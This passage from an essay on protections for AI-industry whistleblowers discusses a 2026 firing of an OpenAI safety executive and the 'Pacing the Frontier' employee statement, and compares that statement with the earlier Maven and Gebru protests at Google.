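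That difficulty remains. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues remark that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation. They are arguing for stronger laws, but the problem they describe is real, so the rule that makes a company prove its reasons may matter more to a dismissed employee than the exact list of protected subjects.

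### The employees' letter of July 2026

Whittaker's answer to retaliation was for employees to act together. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, has 1,134 signatures. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including senior executives.

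The 2026 statement was far safer to sign than the letters about Maven and Gebru had been. Those protesters were demanding that Google change its own conduct, and the Maven letter threatened a contract. The 2026 signers addressed the government and did not refuse any work. OpenAI itself supported them, writing in a response quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the world might one day need to control the pace of AI progress. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. The statement shows that more than a thousand insiders can speak together about the kind of danger Hinton fears, but not that they could safely criticise a product their employer was selling.
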